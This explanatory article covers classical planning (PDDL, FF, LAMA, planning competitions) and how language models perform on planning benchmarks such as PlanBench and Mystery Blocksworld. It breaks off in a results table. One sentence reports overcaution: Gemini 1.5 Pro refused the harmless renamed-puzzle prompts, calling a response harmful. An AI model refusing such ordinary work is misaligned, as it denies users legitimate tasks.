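# What Classical Planning Benchmarks Show About Progress in Language Model Planning

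## Classical planning, its language and its competitions

Classical planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions leading from a known starting situation to a goal. The solver receives a complete description of the problem: the objects, the facts that hold at the start, the available actions and what each action changes. *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice* (Helmert, 2006) gives elevator control, pumping petroleum products through pipelines and solitaire card games as examples. Researchers usually trace the field to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver of the late 1950s.

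For decades the only serious solvers of planning tasks were special-purpose programs called classical planners. More recently, researchers have also given these tasks to large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to continue a text they receive. The tasks make good tests because a program can check any answer exactly and because their difficulty ranges from trivial to extreme. Models up to 2024 failed most of them. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that the best model tested solves more tasks on one benchmark than competition-winning planners do. How much this result shows about planning ability depends on what the tasks demand and how a solver can arrive at an answer.

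### Tasks, actions and plans

Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, state the definition in its simplest form, which goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971. A fact is a statement about particular objects, such as on(c,a), "block c is on block a". A state is the finite set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact outside the set is false. An action o consists of three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(o), its add effects add(o) and its delete effects del(o). The rule for applying an action o in a state S is

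Result(S, o) = (S ∪ add(o)) ∖ del(o), if pre(o) ⊆ S; otherwise undefined.

An action is applicable only when the current state contains all its preconditions. Applying it adds its add effects to the state, removes its delete effects, and leaves every other fact unchanged.

A planning task is a triple (O, I, G), where O is the set of actions, I the initial state and G the set of goal facts. A plan is a sequence of actions from O that can be applied in order from I and ends in a state that contains G. G usually specifies only part of that final state.

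Classical planning leaves out much of what makes everyday planning hard. The solver receives a complete description of the initial state, actions never fail, and only the solver's actions change the state.

Researchers write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed for the first planning competition in 1998. A PDDL description consists of a domain file and a task file. The domain file holds the rules of a planning world: the types of object, the predicates (relations with blanks to fill, such as "on") and the action schemas, which are actions with variables in place of objects. The task file names the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The same domain file can be used for any number of tasks, whether they involve three blocks or several hundred.

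### A three-block example

Blocksworld is a domain in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table, one block at a time. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, concede that it has little direct practical significance, but it has been by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s. In the common version the hand has four actions: pickup(x) lifts a block from the table, putdown(x) returns it there, unstack(x,y) lifts x off y, and stack(x,y) sets x down on y. In PDDL, with the preconditions and effects that Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, gives for unstack, one of the schemas and a complete task look like this:

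```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (handempty))))

(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
         (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on a b) (on b c))))
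```

The effects marked "not" are the delete effects. A block is clear when nothing is on it and the hand is not holding it. At the start, c is on a, and b stands alone. The goal is a tower with a on b and b on c.

This task is known as Sussman's anomaly, and its shortest plan has six actions. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) credits Allen Brown with proposing the task and Gerald Sussman with making it popular.

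| Step | Action | Facts that hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | on(c,a), ontable(a), ontable(b), clear(b), clear(c), handempty |
| 1 | unstack(c,a) | ontable(a), ontable(b), clear(a), clear(b), holding(c) |
| 2 | putdown(c) | ontable(a), ontable(b), ontable(c), clear(a), clear(b), clear(c), handempty |
| 3 | pickup(b) | ontable(a), ontable(c), clear(a), clear(c), holding(b) |
| 4 | stack(b,c) | ontable(a), ontable(c), on(b,c), clear(a), clear(b), handempty |
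| 5 | pickup(a) | ontable(c), on(b,c), clear(b), holding(a) |
| 6 | stack(a,b) | ontable(c), on(b,c), on(a,b), clear(a), handempty |

The final state contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid.

The task became famous because its two goals interfere. Suppose a solver frees a and then achieves on(a,b) before on(b,c): unstack(c,a), putdown(c), pickup(a), stack(a,b), pickup(b), stack(b,c). The first four actions are applicable, but the fifth is not, because pickup(b) has the precondition clear(b), which stack(a,b) deleted. This makes the plan invalid regardless of what follows. If the solver stopped after step 4, every action would be applicable, but the plan would still be invalid because on(b,c) is missing from the final state.

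A plan's length depends on how its domain is written. Gupta and Nau use a single action to move a block directly from one place to another, so the same solution takes three steps in their version.

### How a classical planner finds a plan

Most modern planners search forward from the initial state. They generate the states that the applicable actions lead to, pick one, and repeat until they reach a state that contains the goal. With the hand empty, three blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways, so blind exploration would be enough, but ten blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091 ways. To decide which states to pursue, a planner uses a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal.

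Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF, which outperformed every other fully automatic system at the 2000 competition, derives its estimate from a relaxed version of the task that ignores delete effects, so facts only accumulate. The hand remains "empty" after lifting a block, and a block remains "clear" with another on top of it. From the start of the three-block task, a relaxed plan needs five actions, while the true distance is six: unstack(c,a), pickup(a), stack(a,b), pickup(b), stack(b,c). This is the invalid plan from above without its putdown, and it works in the relaxed task because nothing ever removes clear(b). Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case), so FF uses one that it can extract in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the task's size.

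The estimate can be misleading. Only two actions are applicable at the start, unstack(c,a) and pickup(b). After unstack(c,a), the right choice, the shortest relaxed plan and the shortest real plan both have five actions. After pickup(b), the shortest relaxed plan has only four actions, while the real distance is seven. The relaxed plan puts b on c and then lifts c off a as if b were not there. A greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate, would therefore start with pickup(b) and then stack(b,c). The only action applicable next leads back to a state the search has already visited, so the search returns to unstack(c,a) and continues to the goal. The detour adds two states with three blocks, but on large tasks such detours can use up the whole time limit.

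LAMA, the planner that studies of language models most often use as a baseline, adds a second source of guidance. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. In its example, a box has to travel between two cities connected only by plane, so it must be at the airport and later in the plane. In the three-block task, clear(a) is a landmark because the hand cannot lift a while c is on it. Deciding whether an arbitrary fact is a landmark is in general as hard as planning itself, so LAMA looks for landmarks it can find with little computation. It then estimates the distance to the goal by the number of landmarks still to achieve.

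LAMA evaluates each state it expands with both the landmark count and a variant of FF's estimate. It keeps a separate queue of candidate states for each and alternates between them, so the search can progress with one heuristic when it is stuck with the other. It also keeps extra queues for states reached through actions that either heuristic marks as helpful, and uses these much more heavily whenever the search has just come closer to the goal. After finding a first plan, LAMA restarts from the initial state to look for lower-cost plans. It then ranks states by w·h + g, where g is the cost so far, h is the estimated remaining cost and w is a weight that shrinks from round to round, shifting the emphasis from finding a plan quickly to finding one with a lower cost.

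Planners of this type first ground the task. They replace the variables in every action schema with objects and list each concrete action that results. Three blocks give 18 actions, and the 477 blocks in the largest Blocksworld task in the benchmark of Corrêa and colleagues give 455,058. The number grows much faster for schemas with many variables. A schema with five variables and 100 objects has ten billion combinations, which would exceed the 8 GiB of memory that planners usually get even at one byte each. Good grounding algorithms leave out combinations that can never apply, but in some domains there are few of these. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) singles out Labyrinth, where a maze changes between moves and the agent can eventually get from almost any location to almost any other in one step. Lifted planners avoid the problem by working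 on the schemas directly. A language model does not ground the task either. It reads the PDDL text, which grows with the number of objects and initial facts. On some large tasks, a classical planner can therefore run out of memory before it starts to search, while the model's prompt is still of manageable length.

### Competitions, scores and validation

The International Planning Competition (IPC) has run since 1998, usually every two or three years, and most standard benchmark domains come from it. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran past competitors on modern computers and found steady progress over that time. The 2023 edition had five tracks. The classical track covered planning as defined above, and others dealt with numeric quantities, hierarchies of tasks, and uncertain outcomes. In the Learning Track, a system first studied about a hundred easy tasks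 from a domain and then had to solve 90 unseen ones, some far larger. The organisers scheduled another round of numeric tracks for May and June 2026. Corrêa and colleagues take their domains and their strongest planners from the 2023 competition.

Within the classical track the rules distinguish two kinds of planning. In satisficing planning any valid plan counts. In optimal planning the planner must return a cheapest one, which usually means a shortest one. Taitler and colleagues describe three subtracks with different scoring:

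- In the optimal subtrack a planner gets one point for each task it solves optimally within 30 minutes.
- In the satisficing subtrack the limit is also 30 minutes, and a plan of cost C earns C*/C, where C* is the cost of a reference plan. A plan of cost 8 against a reference of 6 earns 0.75.
- In the agile subtrack only speed matters. A solution within one second earns a full point, and after that the score falls with the logarithm of the time, reaching one half at about 17 seconds and zero at 300.

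Studies of language models mostly report a simpler measure, coverage, which is the number of tasks for which the solver produced a valid plan within the limits. Coverage does not depend on plan length, so a system can have the highest coverage and still write plans that would score poorly in the satisficing subtrack. There is also no partial credit, so a thousand-step plan with one illegal action scores the same as no plan. If a solver got each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would produce a valid plan of that length in about 37 per cent of attempts.

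Taitler and colleagues warn that no year's selection of competition domains represents all possible tasks, and that the winners are not simply the state of the art. LAMA's 2023 results support this warning. LAMA won the satisficing track in 2008 and ran in 2023 only as a baseline, yet just three competitors outscored it in the satisficing subtrack and none did in the agile subtrack.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. The usual tool is VAL, a validator that Richard Howey and Derek Long described in 2003. It takes the domain, the task and the proposed plan, and applies the actions in order from the initial state. The plan fails if an action's preconditions do not hold when VAL reaches it, or if the final state lacks a goal fact. Validation matters more for language models than for planners because a correctly built planner is sound, meaning that it returns only valid plans, while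 a language model has no such guarantee. Corrêa and colleagues run every plan that a model writes through VAL and discard those that fail, which removes false successes. Many planners are also complete, meaning that they find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Language models do not guarantee this either, and a validator cannot supply it, so a model's failure to find a plan is no evidence that the task has no solution.

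### How hard planning is

In general, planning is very hard. Helmert gives the standard results. Deciding whether a task has a plan is PSPACE-complete when the description lists its facts and actions one by one, and EXPSPACE-complete when it uses schemas with variables, as PDDL does. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Planning is hard partly because a task with n facts can have up to 2ⁿ states, and its shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Unless P equals PSPACE, no algorithm can solve all planning tasks in polynomial time.

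These are worst-case results about everything the formalism can express, and the benchmarks are much easier. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that in almost all the benchmark domains of their day, a program could in principle find a non-optimal plan in polynomial time. Helmert similarly found that about half of the competition domains are forms of transport problem, and that most of those have a simple structure that a purpose-built polynomial algorithm can exploit. They were still difficult for general planners, because a general planner has no prior knowledge of any particular domain. A language model may have such knowledge if its training text included discussions of the domain.

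In Blocksworld, finding a valid plan is much easier than finding a shortest one. Gupta and Nau point out that a solver can always put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block and needs no search. A slightly more careful method moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can, and never uses more than twice the optimal number of moves. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard because of what they call deadlocks, groups of blocks that obstruct one another so that at least one must make an extra trip to the table. It is hard to choose the blocks whose extra trips resolve the most deadlocks. The famous Sussman's anomaly contains no deadlock, and their simple method solves it optimally. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux report programs that handle ten thousand blocks in a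 second.

A large task is not always a hard one. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) used search to train a neural network on Blocksworld tasks with fewer than 30 blocks. The trained network solved tasks with 488 blocks without search, choosing one action at a time. It had learned a general policy, which is a procedure that works for any task in the domain.

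In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares of a grid and can never pull them, so one push into a corner may make the task unsolvable. Taitler and colleagues list Sokoban as PSPACE-complete. They contrast it with Spanner, a domain about collecting tools and tightening nuts, where even optimal plans can be found in polynomial time. No efficient strategy can solve every Sokoban task unless P equals PSPACE, and Aichmüller and colleagues name Sokoban as a domain where learning a compact, nearly perfect policy is hard or impossible. Individual Sokoban tasks can still be easy, but success on a broad range of large ones would be better evidence of search than success on Blocksworld tasks of any size.

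### Search, general strategy and recall

A language model can arrive at a valid plan by search, by a general strategy or by recall.

Search means considering alternative sequences of actions, judging them and backing out of the bad ones. A model can do this in writing, and the newer reasoning models produce a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. On the three-block task, a model might repeat the greedy planner's detour in its trace by trying pickup(b) and stack(b,c), working out that a is now at the bottom of a tower of three, and starting again with unstack(c,a).

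A general strategy is a fixed procedure that solves every task of a domain with little or no search. The standard one for Blocksworld is to put all the blocks on the table and rebuild from the bottom. Corrêa and colleagues often found this strategy in the reasoning traces of Google's Gemini. A model that follows it has to keep track of hundreds of blocks without error, but does not have to weigh alternatives.

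Recall means using something stored in training. Sussman's anomaly has been in the planning literature for decades, and a model may reproduce its six-action solution from memory. A model can also recall a strategy for a domain that it recognises. Recall can also cause errors. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024) gave a model they had trained on planning tasks a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, in which "unstack" became "feast" and "pick-up" became "attack". None of its plans was valid, and it tended to disregard the new description and write actions from the original Blocksworld.

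A model can mix the three within one answer. It may recognise Blocksworld, recall the usual strategy, follow it for most of the task and search only where the strategy leaves a choice open. It may also work out a strategy from the rules, which is more impressive than remembering one, though the resulting plan looks the same.

A valid plan alone does not show which of these produced it. On the three-block task, search, the all-to-the-table strategy and a remembered solution would all give the six actions in the table, in the same order, so VAL returns the same verdict for each. Sometimes the plan itself gives a hint. Suppose a stands on b and b on c, with d alone on the table, and the goal is d on b and b on c. Four actions are enough: take a off b, put it down, pick up d and stack it on b. The fixed strategy needs eight because it also dismantles and rebuilds the pair that was already correct.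 An eight-step answer therefore suggests the strategy, while a four-step answer could come from search, a better strategy or memory.

Experiments can separate the routes more reliably by changing the task, because each route is impaired by a different change. Renaming the actions and objects should most impair recall that depends on familiar words. The second route is unavailable in a domain that has no efficient general strategy. Search becomes harder as the number of plausible but wrong continuations grows, even if the names are familiar and the shortest plan stays the same length.

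## PlanBench and the finding that language models could not plan, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, much of the evidence on whether language models can plan came from a research group led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University. The group concluded that language models could not plan. The models it tested are now obsolete, but its main experiment is still a common way to test whether a model depends on familiar words. The experiment changes every name in a task while keeping the logic the same. In 2024, results from OpenAI's o1 supported part of the argument the group had built on this experiment and undermined the rest.

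### The benchmark

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a test suite built from two competition domains, Blocksworld and Logistics. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. The suite has about 26,250 prompts and eight kinds of test. In two, the model writes a plan from scratch, either any valid plan or an optimal one. In the other six, it has to judge a given plan, predict the state after a sequence of actions, replan after an unexpected change, reuse part of a plan in the prompt, apply the pattern of an example plan to a new task, or recognise a familiar goal in a different form.

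The most commonly quoted numbers come from a much smaller part of the suite. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) describe a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld tasks on which the group retested new models as they came out. The tasks have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 actions, which is tiny by classical planning standards. Five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways, so even blind search solves any of these tasks immediately.

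The usual prompt describes the actions and their rules in English, includes at most one solved example, and ends with the new task. A program then translates the model's answer into PDDL so that VAL can check it.

Mystery Blocksworld uses the same 600 tasks but gives the actions and conditions misleading names. The actions pickup, putdown, unstack and stack become attack, succumb, feast and overcome. A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", a block in the hand is in "pain", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The six-step solution to Sussman's anomaly becomes: feast c from a, succumb c, attack b, overcome b from c, attack a, overcome a from b. The prompt still lists every precondition and effect, so it contains all the information a solver needs. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits as names.

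Drew McDermott had already put renamed domains into the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners worked without knowledge of particular domains (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*).

### Scores up to mid-2024

PlanBench first came out before GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and a revision added GPT-4's results. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 206 of the 600 standard tasks, or 34.3 per cent. It solved 26 tasks with misleading names and 12 with random strings as names. Without an example, it solved 210 standard tasks, one task with misleading names and none with random strings.

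People find the standard tasks easy. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 participants one task each, 39 found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

Some of the other PlanBench tests help to explain GPT-4's failures. Given a state and a sequence of actions, GPT-4 correctly identified the resulting state in only 191 of 600 cases. A solver that cannot keep track of what its actions do cannot reliably tell whether the next one is applicable. GPT-4 did much better when the prompt already contained the answer. In one test, the prompt showed a task with its plan, then the same task with the goal facts in a different order. GPT-4 solved 461 of 600 cases but still failed almost a quarter of the time.

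The 2023 study also rechecked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under relaxed rules, much as FF relaxes a task to estimate distances. If the checker ignores both preconditions and delete effects, a plan fails only if some goal fact never becomes true. About 39 per cent of the plans failed even this test. Fine-tuning did not help much either. After fine-tuning on 1,000 solved Blocksworld tasks, the older GPT-3 solved 122 of the 600 test tasks.

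Scores on the standard tasks rose over the following year. By September 2024 the best was 62.6 per cent, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 59.3. Scores on the renamed tasks hardly moved. Valmeekam and colleagues list results for ten models, none of which reached 5 per cent on Mystery Blocksworld. The highest score was still GPT-4's 26 solved tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because it refused to answer the prompts on the grounds that a response would be harmful.

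### The argument from renaming

Changing the names in a problem makes no difference to a planner, but it greatly affected language models' performance. The group therefore argued that the models' successes on standard tasks were more likely due to matching patterns in familiar text than to reasoning from the rules. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls the underlying process "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model reconstructs a probable continuation word by word. On this account, renaming makes retrieval less effective while leaving the planning problem unchanged.

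Changing the names does not, in fact, affect a classical planner. Fast Downward, written by Malte Helmert, solved all 600 tasks in every version, in about a quarter of a second each. But Fast Downward never uses the meaning of a word, whereas people do and can still plan. The study's 50 human participants saw only the standard version, so it is unknown how many would have failed with "feast" and "craves". Sensitivity to names shows that a solver is not a pure symbol manipulator, but it does not show that the solver does not reason.

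The size of the effect on models of that generation is also beyond doubt, although it depended somewhat on the prompt. When the solved example spelled out the state before and after every action and GPT-4 had to do the same, its Mystery score rose from 26 to 54, while its score on standard tasks rose by only eight. GPT-4 also solved 210 standard tasks from an English description but 106 from the equivalent PDDL, although both used the familiar names.

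The inference from this drop to pattern matching is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because unreliable reasoning could produce a similar drop. Suppose a model works through a plan one action at a time, with a fixed chance of getting each one right. For an eight-action plan, a success rate of 87 per cent per action gives about 34 per cent valid plans, and a rate of 68 per cent gives about 4 per cent. Strange names could therefore reduce GPT-4's standard score to its Mystery score by making each step only moderately harder.

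If errors accumulated in this way, however, GPT-4 should have solved far more of the short tasks than of the long ones. Valmeekam and colleagues compared the plan lengths of the tasks it solved with those of the whole set and found that shorter tasks were not necessarily easier for it. Retrieval fits this result better, since a familiar-looking long task can be easier to complete than an unusual short one.

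In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Mystery tasks with a dictionary that translated every term, explaining for example that "attack" means picking up a block from the table. GPT-4 scored 10 per cent, although a model that could translate the task, solve it and translate the plan back should have come close to its score on the standard version. The group therefore had good grounds for its view of the models of 2023 and early 2024.

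Test scores alone cannot establish the stronger claim that models of this kind cannot plan at all. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) support it with an argument about computation in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens and takes constant time to produce each one. They argue that hard problems need more computation than easy ones, so a system that uses the same amount on both cannot be reasoning in a principled way. Their example is asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements, yes or no. No procedure is certain to settle every such question in finite time, yet the model answers as quickly as it would answer any other yes-or-no question.

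This objection is sound for a model that has to answer at once, but much weaker for one that can write at length first, because total computation grows with the number of tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this reply in a footnote, noting that asking for intermediate steps, or training on them, changes the original prompt or training. That is true, but it leaves open what a language model could do after such training.

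### What o1 changed

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, in September 2024. Valmeekam and colleagues tested them within a week. OpenAI hides the models' reasoning traces from users. The table also includes DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from early 2025, whose scores come from the leaderboard in the group's code repository, *LLMs and Planning*. GPT-4 had one example in its prompt, and the other models had none.

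| Solver | Standard names, 600 tasks | Misleading names, 600 tasks | Random strings, 600 tasks | Longer tasks with standard names, 110 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 10% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.1% | 43.3% | 25.8% | 53.6% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

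The comparison between Llama and o1-mini supports part of the original argument. Llama solved more of the standard tasks, but o1-mini solved more than twenty times as many of the Mystery tasks. Evidently, a good score on tasks with familiar names did not reliably indicate how well a model could work from the rules.

The result with random strings was the strongest evidence against the claim that models only retrieve. Mystery Blocksworld had been public since 2022 and might have been in o1's training data, so the group generated new random names for the 2024 test. o1-preview still solved 224 of the 600 tasks, while earlier models given no example had solved none. It may have recognised the structure of Blocksworld behind the strings and recalled the usual strategy, but it still had to work out the role of each string and apply the rules in an unfamiliar vocabulary. GPT-4 could barely do this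 even with a dictionary.

The group accepted that o1 was different, describing earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as apparently trained to be an "approximate reasoner". It kept the claim that language models cannot plan in its paper's title because it put o1 in a separate category, the large reasoning model. Yet the group's best guess was that o1 was a modified GPT-4o with additional reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outcomes. If so, the limit came from how developers had trained and used language models until then, and further training could raise it.

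o1 also exposed a problem with the way the argument uses the drop. Random names cost o1-preview 60 percentage points, more than GPT-4's entire standard score. If a large drop proved that a solver was merely matching patterns, the same would have to hold for o1-preview, which solved more than a third of the tasks in an invented vocabulary. The score that remains after renaming is more informative than the size of the fall. A model can rely heavily on familiar words and still be able to reason without them some of the time.

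o1's computation also varied with the task, as the constant-time objection would require of a real reasoner. It took an average of 40 seconds on standard tasks, 83 on Mystery tasks and 111 on those with random strings. On Mystery tasks, the length of its hidden trace rose with the length of the shortest plan.

### Where o1 still failed

The group next tested o1-preview on 110 larger Blocksworld tasks with standard names, 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. It solved 23.6 per cent, mostly tasks that needed fewer than 28 actions. The drop is steeper than accumulated small errors would explain. If the 97.8 per cent on the original set reflects a constant error rate per action over plans of about eight actions, the same rate would give about 92 per cent at 30 actions. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped reasoning tokens in the preview version, which may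 have lowered the score. DeepSeek R1 solved 53.6 per cent of the same tasks a few months later.

In other domains, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 solved 94 per cent of Logistics tasks (52 per cent after renaming) and 12.7 per cent of Sokoban tasks. Logistics has simple general strategies and Sokoban has no known efficient one, so the gap suggests that o1 was much better at following a procedure than at search.

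Impossible tasks were even harder for o1-preview. The group took 100 tasks from the original set and made each unsolvable by adding one goal fact. o1-preview recognised only 27 as unsolvable, including one that required c to be on d and d to be on c. For 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the other 54 it wrote out a full plan, which could not be correct. When the names were random, it recognised 16 per cent of the impossible tasks. It also called 11.5 per cent of the solvable tasks with random names impossible. Earlier models generally did not make this mistake because they hardly ever called any task impossible.

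Some of the model's justifications relied on incorrect readings of the problem. It once treated on(a,c) as satisfied because a was on b and b was on c, even though the prompt contained the full PDDL definitions, which rule out that reading.

o1-preview's accuracy was also expensive. One hundred tasks cost $42.12 with o1-preview, compared with $1.80 with GPT-4 and $0.65 with GPT-4o. The group spent $1,897.55 on o1 in the first week. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at practically no cost, was about 150 times faster than o1-preview on the standard tasks, and returned only valid plans. This comparison is fair for tasks already written in PDDL, but less relevant to tasks described only in ordinary language, which a planner cannot read.

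### Proposals, checkers and later scores

Kambhampati and colleagues think language models can still help with planning, which they divide into two parts. A planner needs knowledge of the domain, such as which actions exist and what they require, and it has to assemble that knowledge into a sequence whose steps do not interfere with one another. They argue that models are good sources of the knowledge but bad at assembling it. Many reports of successful planning by language models involved things like wedding plans, where nobody executes the plan step by step and interference between steps goes unnoticed.

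They propose letting the model suggest plans and having external programs check them, a design they call LLM-Modulo. As with VAL, the checker rules out invalid plans but cannot make the model propose a valid one. The 2023 study had already tested this approach on tasks that GPT-4 had failed, 50 from each domain. With up to 15 rounds of error messages from VAL, GPT-4 solved 41 of the Blocksworld tasks and 35 of the Logistics tasks, but only five of the Mystery tasks. A checker raised o1's score on the longer Blocksworld tasks from about 24 per cent to 98.2 per cent.

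The statement that models need external checkers can be about accuracy or about guarantees. It was right about GPT-4's accuracy, but became less true with each better model, including o1. Higher scores do not remove the need for a checker to guarantee that a plan is correct, because a model that is right 99 times in 100 still cannot certify which answer is wrong.

The group's later work puts more weight on guarantees and cost. In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) evaluate reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, and report that such models can be significantly more accurate than earlier ones. They call accuracy alone "misleading and incomplete" because queries are slow and their cost is high and unpredictable. In a case study, other ways of spending the same money on computation did just as well. This position is considerably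 more modest than the claim that models cannot plan, and part of it depends on the prices of the time.

By then the original 600 tasks no longer separated strong models. DeepSeek R1 led o1-preview by only 1.3 percentage points, or eight tasks. The two models still differed on the harder sets, where o1-preview was ahead on tasks with changed names and R1 was far ahead on longer tasks. Renaming and length evidently test different abilities, and the original set had become too easy to measure either.

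More recent results suggest that language models can now solve Mystery Blocksworld too. A 2026 revision of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added newer models. Without any tools, Google's Gemini-3-flash scored 97.0 per cent on Mystery Blocksworld, 96.8 on standard Logistics and 97.5 on Logistics with misleading names. The original argument that language models could not plan rested on a drop in scores when the names were changed. This model shows no such drop, at least on small tasks with names that have been public for years. It may have learned those names, and only a test with new ones could rule that out.

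OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 33.3 per cent on the same Mystery tasks, which would put it behind o1-preview. That score is probably a poor measure of its ability. It averaged about 28 per cent over the study's four PlanBench sets, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6, probably because GPT-5.4 ran with little or no reasoning before its answers. The scoring was also less exact than in the original studies. Each score comes from three runs of 50 problems, and GPT-5-mini judged every plan by comparing it with a reference solution, so it may have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the Mystery score varied by 6 percentage points and the Logistics score by 10. Differences of a few points between strong models are therefore meaningless here, and comparing the strongest models requires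 larger tasks, new names and a validator such as VAL.

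## Language models against competition-winning planners

In November 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp published *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study that combined larger tasks, new names and strict validation. They gave three reasoning models 360 tasks modelled on those of the 2023 planning competition and compared the results with LAMA's. Their 2026 revision, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added newer models and two winners of the 2023 competition. In it, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks and the best planner solved 234.

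### Tasks and rules

The tasks come from eight of the ten domains in the competition's Learning Track. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks per domain, with the same distribution of sizes as in the competition. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen any of the tasks in training, although the domains are old and well known. The Blocksworld tasks have from 5 to 477 blocks, while the largest of PlanBench's 600 standard tasks has five. LAMA's longest plan has 1,194 actions in Blocksworld and 1,438 in Miconic, where a lift takes passengers to their floors.

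The new tasks seem to be about as hard as the competition's own. LAMA solved 57 per cent of them. It earned 51 per cent of the possible points in the same eight domains of the 2023 Learning Track, according to the scores that Taitler and colleagues list. In that competition, it lost points for long plans as well as for unsolved tasks.

Each model got one prompt and one attempt per task. The prompt describes the model as a "highly-skilled professor in AI planning", names the domain, and gives the PDDL domain and task files. Two solved examples from other domains follow, one from Logistics and one from Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. The prompt ends with a short checklist of reminders, such as that each action must be applicable in the state where it occurs. The models could not run code or use any other tool, and VAL checked every plan.

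Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, the limits used in the competition's satisficing subtrack. LAMA stopped at its first plan, since finding better plans would not raise its coverage. The other two planners were Scorpion Maidu, which won the satisficing subtrack in 2023, and DecStar, which won the agile subtrack.

Maidu and DecStar won on seven other domains, so neither was necessarily the strongest planner for these eight. Fast Downward Stone Soup, a baseline that divides its time among several planner configurations, had the highest score in the 2023 Learning Track. It earned 16 per cent more points than LAMA in the eight domains. Maidu solved 15 per cent more of the new tasks than LAMA, a similar margin, so it is a reasonable representative of the best general planners of 2023.

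### Totals and domains

| Solver | Tasks solved (of 360) | Share | Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 68.1% | – |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 65.0% | 11 tasks |
| DecStar | 227 | 63.1% | 18 tasks |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 56.9% | 40 tasks |
| LAMA | 204 | 56.7% | 41 tasks |

The scores behind these totals vary widely between domains. The next table lists the scores of LAMA and GPT-5 in the first version of the study, out of 45 tasks per domain. The last column shows whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or Maidu scored higher in the revised version.

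| Domain | What the solver has to do | Largest task | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro or Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 284 children | 18 | 38 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Spanner | Collect spanners on the way to a gate and tighten nuts there | 474 spanners | 15 | 45 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 477 blocks | 28 | 21 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
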